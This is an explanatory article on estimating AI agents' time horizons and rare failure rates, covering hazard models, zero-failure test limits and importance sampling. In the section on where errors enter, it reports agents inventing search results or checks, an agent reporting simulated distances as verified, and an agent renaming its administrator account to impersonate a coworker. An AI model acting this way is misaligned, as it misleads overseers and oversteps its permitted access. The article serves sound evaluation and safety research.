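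Multiplying task length by the same factor need not add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that it does. They found that difficulty for AI agents hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

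Much of the error in these estimates is common to all the models, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's estimate. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any single model's horizon. The measure is more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often one of them will fail.

### A half-life for agents

METR chose its curve because it fitted the data, without a theory of how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed one. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Such a constant hazard rate gives

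success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

which is p^n again with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon h becomes a half-life, as for a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so 90% becomes 81%, and doubling again makes it 66%.

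The horizon at any other success rate is then a fixed fraction of the half-life:

horizon at p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have a 90% horizon of 91 minutes, about a seventh as long. Its 99% horizon would be under 9 minutes, about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would divide the horizon by about ten.

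Ord found that a constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He noticed that people did better on long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, when a constant hazard would have reduced it to 6%.

Figures from real work show a similar pattern for agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the hazard were constant, they would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. In March the estimates were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard would imply about 5% for the longer tasks. The tasks differ at each length and vary widely, which is the main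 difficulty in interpreting the curve. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing code to run finished models.

### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve that medical statisticians use for survival times:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. With k at 0.6, for example, the hazard eight hours into a task would be 44% of its level after one hour.

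Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. These estimates suggested that agents became less likely to fail once they had survived the start of a task, and that people showed the same tendency more strongly. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis in response.

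Hamilton's data could not settle whether his curve or METR's was better. Each fitted seven models best. The two nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data is, and separate at the high success rates that a user would want. An invented agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours makes the problem visible. For METR's curve and the Weibull, the 80% horizon below is set to 2 hours, in line with the ratio Kwa and colleagues found:

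| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 47 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |

The 90% horizons from METR's curve and the Weibull differ by only 6 minutes, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of two and the 99.9% horizons by a factor of nearly four. This comparison understates how much the models can disagree because it forces them to match at 80%, which separate fits to real data need not do. Ord reports that the 99% horizon was 20 times shorter with the Weibull than with METR's curve. He finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but thinks it is sounder to conclude that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

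Collecting more of the usual data would help only slowly. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has about 230. METR also cites the number of tasks needed as a reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. It adds that the tasks would have to be very short and that a few broken ones could distort the result. For example, even a perfect agent would score 99% if a bug made 1 task in 100 impossible.

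### Easy and hard tasks in the same suite

A more basic objection to the falling hazard rate is that METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, so it doesn't show how the risk of failure changes between the first and eighth hours of a single task.

In a hypothetical suite, half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy. An agent has a half-life of 1 hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones, and its hazard is constant within any one task.

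| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

The average success rate drops by 27% over the first hour, but by only about 6% an hour between four and eight hours. The average alone suggests that the hazard falls steeply, but the drop slows because almost all the remaining successes at eight hours come from easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) calculated in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* how much it weakens the evidence for a falling hazard.

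Zhao's argument assumes that tasks of equal human length can differ in difficulty for an agent, which is plainly true of METR's tasks. METR reports that among its tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Mathematically, whenever the slope β of METR's curve is 1 or less, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks reproduces the curve exactly, and so does a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. In Zhao's model, where each task has its own difficulty but all share the same shape k, any k of at least β is possible. The same holds for the Weibull, so Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 implies only that k within a task is 0.6 or more. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, fitting a Weibull to the results gave a k of 0.53.

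No number of additional tasks would solve this if the agent attempted each one only once. But two runs of the same task face the same difficulty, and whether they agree carries the missing information. In the invented suite, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 25% for hard tasks and 92% for easy ones, an average of 58%. That equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a two-hour task, because under a constant hazard, doing a task twice is exactly as risky as doing one twice as long. If the hazard rises within a task, doubling the length more than doubles the risk, so the match comes at less than twice the length. If it falls, the match comes at more than twice. In Zhao's model,

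chance that both runs succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

If an agent's chance of completing a task falls with task length along a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, its pass^2 (the chance that two runs both succeed) at one length equals its single-run success rate at a longer length. The longer length is 1.4 times the original when k is 2 and four times when k is 0.5. An evaluator can therefore plot both rates against task length and calculate k from the ratio of the lengths at which the two curves reach the same value.

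This works only if several assumptions hold, none of which METR's data can confirm. Two runs of a task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and researchers must not have rerun tasks selectively in a way that changes the mix. Zhao's estimates also assume that METR's curve describes average success correctly. Any claim about what happens during a task further assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one.

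Zhao applied the method to 41,629 METR runs on the original 170 tasks and 24,008 on the larger suite that METR (2026) released in January 2026. The main analyses found no statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model.

For stronger models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, some evidence suggests a rising hazard instead. All five such models in the original suite showed a rise, even when Zhao compared only runs launched in separate batches. This check matters because runs launched together may share a faulty server or produce nearly identical output, which makes their results agree more often than the task's difficulty would explain and looks like a rising hazard. In the larger suite, nine of ten strong models showed a rise in the basic analysis. Only five had enough runs in separate batches to repeat the check, and three of those still showed a rise. On tasks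 that people had been timed completing, the rise was not statistically clear for any of the ten.

In another analysis that Zhao cites, requiring four successes in a row instead of one made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. A constant hazard would have made it four times shorter, and a falling hazard would have shortened it even more.

A k above 1 could still mean either that errors build up during a task, as they did in the running-total experiment, or that each minute of an eight-hour task is harder for an agent than each minute of a one-hour task, from the first minute. Zhao's method cannot distinguish these explanations because no task in METR's suite appears at two lengths.

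A company that sends its agent a stream of new jobs resembling METR's can read its average success rate from the curve, however the hazard changes within a task. But the curve can't help someone decide whether to check a job that has gone well for six hours before letting it run for another six. A falling hazard would favour leaving the job alone, while a rising one would favour stopping to check it or breaking it into shorter pieces. The claim that the hazard falls during a task has lost its support, and the claim that it rises has some support, but only under untested assumptions.

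### Where errors enter a run

A curve of successes and failures doesn't show what happened during each run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) at Villanova University tried to trace failures back to their origins. They analysed 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. For each run, the annotator had to find the earliest error that led to the final failure, any later evidence against it, and how the agents responded.

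The annotator was a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which read each trajectory in full and followed a written protocol. Wang and colleagues had no second set of human annotations to measure its reliability against, but 88 of the runs had existing human labels for the decisive mistake. Claude's choice was within one step of the human one in 59% of these runs. It was earlier than the human choice in 37 and later in 11.

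In those 88 runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, the most common cause was a bad decision made with adequate information (42%). In 26%, an agent invented something, such as a search result or a check it had never made, and in 11% an agent misread or ignored an observation.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified. When agents responded to a flagged problem, usually with a new plan or another attempt, they never fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

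The 18% figure needs careful interpretation because the protocol asks for the earliest error that led to the failure, which pulls the answer towards the start. A failing agent may also continue long after its mistake, and each extra step makes the mistake look earlier as a share of the run. More than half of the runs came from a system whose runs were typically nine or ten steps long, and in those runs 18% of the way through is about the second step. The figure is compatible with a rising, constant or falling hazard. However, an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories, cited by Wang and colleagues, offers some support for early errors, since the first error there also tended to come early and its symptoms much later.

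The study contains only failures, so the 72% has no comparison group. Successful runs may also include early errors, along with the evidence that led agents to correct them. Without data on those runs, we can't tell how much an ignored contradiction raises the chance of failure. The finding does show that in many failures, someone reading the trajectory could have found the problem before the run ended. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, while restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. They did not test either remedy by rerunning the agents.

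### Building suites for long tasks

The gap in METR's data is a reason to test agents on the same task at several lengths. In the longer versions, later work has to depend on earlier work. METR points out that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because an agent can treat each one afresh. An evaluator could instead ask an agent to reconcile one week of transactions, then one month, then six months, with each week's closing balance carried into the next. The one-week version would be the first week of the six-month version, so the evaluator would no longer have to assume that short tasks behave like the beginnings of long ones.

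The evaluator could also borrow from Sinha and colleagues and plant a wrong balance in week two of some runs. If the agent finds and corrects it, the later weeks should be as accurate as in clean runs. If the agent carries the balance forward but makes no new mistakes, its final total will be wrong by exactly the size of the planted error. A rise in new mistakes would suggest self-conditioning. The evaluator could not tell the last two cases apart from the final score alone, because both would count as failures.

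Each version needs several runs, even though this leaves fewer runs for new tasks. Zhao suggests starting them at different times and recording each start time, so that a shared server fault is not mistaken for a property of the agent. Zhao also warns against dropping tasks that every model or no model can solve, a common way to tidy up a suite, because doing so biased the estimates towards a falling hazard in simulations.

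Evaluators who keep whole trajectories can trace a wrong answer to an error made hours earlier, and sometimes discover that the agent was not responsible. In one group of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the system. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the published labels attributed the failure to an agent other than the one that had crashed. An agent's failure rate estimated from such runs would include crashes caused by the filter.

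Checking only the final answer also misses damage done along the way. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A grader that checked only the code and the server would miss the renamed account, just as one that checked only the refund database would miss a skipped identity check. Comparing the whole system before and after the run, and checking the differences against a list of changes the task allows, would catch the renamed account.

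## How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose the refund agent's grader compares the whole system before and after every run and never misses a harmful change. If the developer runs 1,000 tests and the grader flags nothing, that result rules out some failure rates but not others.

### The 3/n limit

As in the earlier 200-run example, an agent with a harmful failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure. An evaluator can ask how high p could be before a clean record became a 1-in-20 fluke. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives

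95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A different confidence level changes only that number. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to controllers trained by trial and error, and reports that ruling out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence takes about 45 episodes without a failure.

Drug regulators use the same rule for a side effect that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule can make a side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is the highest plausible rate given the data, and the true rate may be far lower or zero.

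The table assumes that a run costs $2, including grading, and that people will start 2 million runs a week after release.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Weekly failures at that limit | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 60,000 | $200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 6,000 | $2,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | $60,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 2 | $6 million |

A company that trains its own models can afford $60,000, but testing an agent on long jobs costs far more. If a two-day coding run costs $200, then 30,000 runs cost $6 million and take two months with 1,000 copies of the agent running in parallel.

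Publicly available safety suites are much smaller than this. The largest of the eight examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) had 2,100 items. Passing all 2,100 would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 700.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It doesn't mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the developer knew beforehand.

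Good agents often fail the test too. An agent that fails in 1 of 20,000 runs has half the failure rate that a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 585,000. A developer can make the test more forgiving, and still support the same limit, by increasing it to about 47,400 runs and allowing one failure. But the developer has to choose that rule in advance, because extending the test whenever a failure occurs gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

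Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more runs than ruling one out. About 300,000 runs without a failure would rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating such a rate with a standard error of a tenth of its size takes about 10 million runs, so they look for methods that need fewer.

### Repeating the same tasks

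Few developers have 30,000 different tasks. Writing 300 and running each one 100 times is cheaper, but runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so each repeat adds less information than a new task would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective runs = n / design effect

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. Repeat runs are as informative as runs of new tasks if ρ is 0, but they add nothing if ρ is 1, because each task then either always fails or never fails. In that case, 300 tasks provide only as much information as 300 independent runs, however often the evaluator repeats them.

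| How the 30,000 runs are divided | ρ | Design effect | Effective runs | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tasks, once each | – | 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 tasks, 10 times each | 0.1 | 1.9 | 15,789 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 300 tasks, 100 times each | 0.1 | 10.9 | 2,752 | 1 in 920 |
| 300 tasks, 100 times each | 0.5 | 50.5 | 594 | 1 in 200 |

Kaur points out that the correction is rough when there are no failures. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which draws each task's failure rate from a beta distribution. For the last row, the limit under that model is about 1 in 520 instead of 1 in 200, which is still far above 1 in 10,000.

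Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if each run succeeded or failed independently, at the rate the fitted curve predicts for a task of that length. The main reason for the gap may be that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Zhao compared runs launched together with runs launched separately and found no clear difference in how often they agreed, although the check would usually have missed a correlation as small as 0.1.

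METR's figures cover ordinary successes and failures, and rare harmful failures could be more or less clustered than these. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) provide evidence from chat responses, at lower failure rates, in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety suite, 150 times each. Gemma 3n E4B gave an unsafe response 0.63% of the time. If every prompt had carried that risk, about 61% would have drawn at least one unsafe response, but only 5% did. The failures were concentrated on a few prompts, and a suite without those prompts would have made the model look much safer.

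Repeating a prompt a few times does not reliably reveal whether it can draw an unsafe response. The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 4,923 prompts safely in all five tries. When each of those prompts was run 150 more times, 790 of them (16%) drew at least one unsafe response.

If a developer only wants the average failure rate on the suite's 300 tasks, the 3/n limit holds even when the tasks differ in difficulty. The discount applies to claims about tasks the agent hasn't encountered, which the developer needs when deciding whether to release it.

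Evaluators also have to specify what counts as one trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Kaur points out that the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, therefore can't be calculated. Similarly, 100 messages from a human attacker count as a single trial if the attacker chooses each one based on the last reply.

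### False alarms

The calculations so far assume a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the grader catches every real failure but also flags 0.5% of good runs, and that the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In a 30,000-run test, it would flag about 153 runs, of which about three would be real failures, so about 98% of the flags would be false alarms. Even an agent that never failed would have practically no chance of finishing the test with no flagged runs.

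Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests. It uses the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures that it flags) and its specificity (the share of good runs that it leaves alone):

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 99.5% and the grader flags 0.508% of runs, the formula gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

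For rare failures, though, the formula is accurate only if the specificity is known almost exactly. If the grader really flags 0.51% of good runs and the developer believes it flags 0.5%, the formula gives 2.3 failures in 10,000 runs, more than twice the true rate. If it really flags 0.48%, the formula gives a negative failure rate. People would have to check about 500,000 good runs to reduce the standard error on the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percentage points, and that error would still be as large as the failure rate itself. Chance adds more error, because the number of false alarms in 30,000 runs will typically vary by about 12 either way, compared with three real failures.

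The correction also fails if the grader flags good and bad runs equally often, because the denominator is then zero. It is unreliable, too, if the grader's error rates differ between the runs used to calibrate it and the runs being tested, as the AIRBench study shows. One author scored 200 responses by hand. The automated judge caught 76.0% of the failures in that sample, and 81.1% of the responses it flagged were real failures, which implies that it flagged 17 of the 104 good responses, or 16%. It cannot have raised false alarms at that rate across all of Gemma's responses, because it flagged only 0.63% of them. The hand-scored sample presumably contained many more borderline cases. Putting the error rates from that sample into the formula would give Gemma a failure rate of minus 26%.

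Having people read the flagged runs is usually better than correcting the total. Reading 153 trajectories is manageable and removes the false alarms if the readers judge correctly, but it doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches 76% of failures, 30,000 runs count as 22,800 in the 3/n formula, and the limit rises to 1 in 7,600.

### Many attempts at one dangerous task

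The 3/n limit applies to a single run, but an agent attempting a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure, may be able to keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assurance from a clean record then depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails.

One reanalysis used a published test in which evaluators had divided a task into four milestones. The evaluators ran the agent ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and it failed all 40 runs. If every failure in real use sent the agent back to the beginning, it would need four successes in a row to finish the task. The results would then show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent kept every milestone it passed, the results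 would support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

A coding agent that saves its files keeps much of its progress, so its developer should lean towards the lower figure. Even that figure is valid only if the agent does no better from states it reaches itself than from those the evaluators prepared, and the test doesn't check this.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

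Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a first failure falls to 1.3 years. AI agents partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and an agent that handles refunds doesn't need a one-in-a-billion failure rate. But Butler and Finelli also warned that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it, and this can happen with long agent runs.

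Finding and fixing failures doesn't remove the need for long tests. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analysed the debugging of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Common faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only a long period without failures can give confidence that it hasn't. A developer who retrains a model after a failed test has the same problem, because the earlier clean runs came from a different agent.

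By 2011, faster computers had made much longer tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and observed that with longer tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the testers can trust the program that judges the results. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that people had attributed to them. The lowest failure rate a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the other evidence about it and the testing budget.

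Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the zero-failure limit to road deaths. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

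Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, has since passed 100 million miles without a human driver. But it collected this evidence in deployment, on public roads, so other people bore any risk. Even if nobody had died in the first 100 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would have been 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate in the RAND study.

Waymo has stronger evidence about injury crashes, which are more common, and reports far fewer of them than human drivers have over the same distance. A large difference in a common outcome becomes clear long before any difference in a rare one. Agent developers can similarly count skipped identity checks as well as stolen refunds, but they then need a reason to think that the two rise and fall together.

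### Evidence from before the test

The 3/n formula leaves out any earlier evidence about the agent, and developers object that they usually have some. The simplest Bayesian way to include this evidence is to express it as an equivalent number of clean runs, b, which changes the limit to 3/(n + b). If the earlier evidence is equivalent to 15,000 clean runs, another 15,000 clean runs are enough to reach a limit of 1 in 10,000.

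Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful design and proof make it more likely that a system has no fault of a given kind, which is not the same as showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs. For example, a scaffold might block refunds until the identity check has passed. If its engineers are 90% sure that the block has no gap, and an agent would slip through any gap in 1 run of 1,000, then 3,000 clean runs lower the probability of a gap from 10% to about 0.5%. If the agent would slip through only once in 100,000 runs, the same test lowers it only to 9.7%.

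This reasoning suits a block written in ordinary code, which engineers can inspect line by line. They have much weaker grounds for being 90% sure that a language model will never produce a particular output. A clean record for last year's model is also weak evidence about a new model unless the developer can show that the two fail in similar ways. Someone also needs to have checked that the process works. Littlewood and Strigini complained that people had little hard evidence that the recommended practices for safety-critical software improved the chances of success, and that they didn't agree on what a developer who followed those practices could claim.

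If the earlier evidence is sound, it can save a great deal of testing. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to keep an important role because safety claims are rarely certain. An expert might be 95% sure that an agent's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, but unable to say anything about the other 5%. In the worst case, the agent always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance that the next run fails is just over 5%. After only 300 clean runs, the worst-case chance falls to about 1 in 6,000. Without the expert, 300 clean runs would give an upper limit of 1 in 100. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the expert's 95% confidence, which 300 runs are far too few to check.

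## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

A developer who lacks the resources for 3 million failure-free runs can try to learn more from each run. A count of failures does not distinguish a run that was one step from failure from one that never came close. It also leaves out the probabilities that a language model calculates for everything it writes. Statisticians have long used such information to estimate the probability of rare events in finance and manufacturing, and researchers are now adapting their methods to language models.

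### Making a failure common and correcting for it

Suppose the refund agent sometimes pays the wrong person when two customers share a name. One customer in 10,000 has a namesake, and the agent gets a tenth of those cases wrong, so its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. In 1,000 ordinary test runs, it has a 99% chance of showing no failures. If the developer instead gives half of the test customers a namesake, about 50 of the 1,000 runs will fail.

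Namesakes are 5,000 times as common in this test as in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for that by giving each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the case in ordinary use / probability of the case in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed runs / number of runs

Each of the 50 failures has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. With ordinary customers, the developer would need about 5 million runs to see 50 failures.

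The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off if the agent can also fail with customers who have no namesake. These customers have a weight of about 2, so one failure among them would raise the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 500. If such failures are possible but none occurs in the 1,000 runs, the estimate will be too low and the developer will have no warning.

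In this example, the developer already knows that namesakes cause failures. Kim and colleagues use a program to find which inputs cause them. They took nine school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Their program uses the cross-entropy method, which first samples all versions equally, then in each later round samples more often the names and numbers that appeared in the previous round's failures. After ten rounds, it estimates the failure rate with weights like those above. This works when failures cluster, as they often did. On one problem, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

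The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, but most were below 10 and a few were negligible. The failure rates were often between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and most estimates had a standard error of around 1% of the rate. The estimates were precise enough to rank models that an ordinary benchmark would show as tied. On one problem, all three models tested were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen2.5-Math failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

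An agent's failures may cluster less than these did. Kim and colleagues asked each question several times and counted a failure only when the majority answer was wrong, which filters out one-off slips. An agent that issues a refund makes only one attempt, so no vote filters out its slips. For Qwen2.5-Math on one problem, the saving was 16-fold with a vote among 16 answers but under fourfold with a vote among four. The program also needs some failures to learn from. When it found none, Kim and colleagues could give only an upper limit of about 1 in 190,000, much as the 3/n rule would.

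### Changing the model instead of the inputs

Some failures have no obvious trigger. Given the same request 100,000 times, a model might refuse 99,999 times and comply once. In that case, researchers can alter the model so that the failure becomes common, collect outputs from the altered version, and weight each failure by

weight = probability that the original model writes this output / probability that the altered model writes it

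A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each. The weight of a whole output is therefore a product with one factor per token, and small differences multiply. In an invented case, the factor at each step is either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. A standard measure, the effective sample size, then equals the number of runs divided by 1.01^L, where L is the number of steps:

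| Steps in each run | Effective sample size of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9,053 |
| 100 | 3,697 |
| 1,000 | Less than 1 |

At 1,000 steps, nearly all the runs have tiny weights and a few have enormous ones, so the estimate depends on whether one of those few turns up. An agent that works for hours can write many thousands of tokens. Replies from customers and tools don't make this worse, because customers and tools respond the same way to either version of the model, so the probabilities of their replies cancel. Reweighting the inputs also avoids the problem, since the weight of a namesake is the same however long the run lasts.

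For single answers, the method works well down to about 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Using altered versions of the models, the researchers could match such direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

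They could not check smaller probabilities because their reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, and they left out requests for which none of those answers was harmful. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no direct count could confirm. The same automated judge scored answers from the original and altered models, so the comparison would not expose the judge's mistakes.

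Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may poorly predict the failure rate in use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests, without trying to trick the models being tested, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, rewording raised the probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) checked estimates for much rarer events, with probabilities down to 1 in a billion. They chose simple events, such as a particular token appearing in a short passage, so that they could calculate the true probability independently, using the chance that the model gave that token at each position. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token passages by GPT-2 Small, their method needed about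 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Direct counting would have needed about 92 million. Even including the computing needed to alter the model, their method used about 950 times less computing than direct counting.

For more common events, altering the model can use more compute than it saves. When the event was three given words appearing in a set order, which had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole procedure used more than twice as much compute as direct counting. The savings were also generally smaller with Gemma-2, a larger model.

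This method needs no examples of the failure, but it needs a rule for recognising the failure and a signal that rises as the model gets closer to it. If the signal doesn't rise along one route to the failure, the altered model may rarely take that route. Evaluators usually check for problems by looking at the spread of the weights, but Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can look stable even when the sample is missing a whole route.

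### When the altered model fails in different ways

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that a missing route can badly distort an estimate. They studied versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write more secure code. In their opening example, 2,000 outputs from before the training and 2,000 from after it would typically contain no failures, so a developer could not tell whether the training had helped. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand outputs just to show whether the failure rate had risen or fallen.

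ALE compares the model before and after training to build an altered version in which insecure code is common. It then extrapolates back to the real models, assuming that each unit of alteration multiplies the failure rate by the same factor. For example, if the rate is 10% at a strength of 4 and falls tenfold with each unit removed, the unaltered model should fail once in 100,000 outputs. ALE needs only one graded batch of about 1,000 outputs to find this factor, because it can calculate how much more probable each failed output would become under a slightly stronger alteration.

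Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three, at failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 or slightly below. Importance sampling on the same outputs was about as accurate for one-line expressions, which could fail in only one way, but it was sometimes far less accurate for whole functions, which can be insecure in several ways. In one case, the altered model's failures included none of the insecure programs found by direct counting. The importance sampling estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 80, while the straight-line estimate was 31% too high.

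Some of the straight-line estimates were also far off, including one that was eight times too low and another that was five times too high. Importance sampling was usually the better choice when the altered model failed in the same ways as the original. But to confirm that the failures match, an evaluator has to collect failures from the original model, which these methods are meant to avoid.

### Splitting a failure into stages

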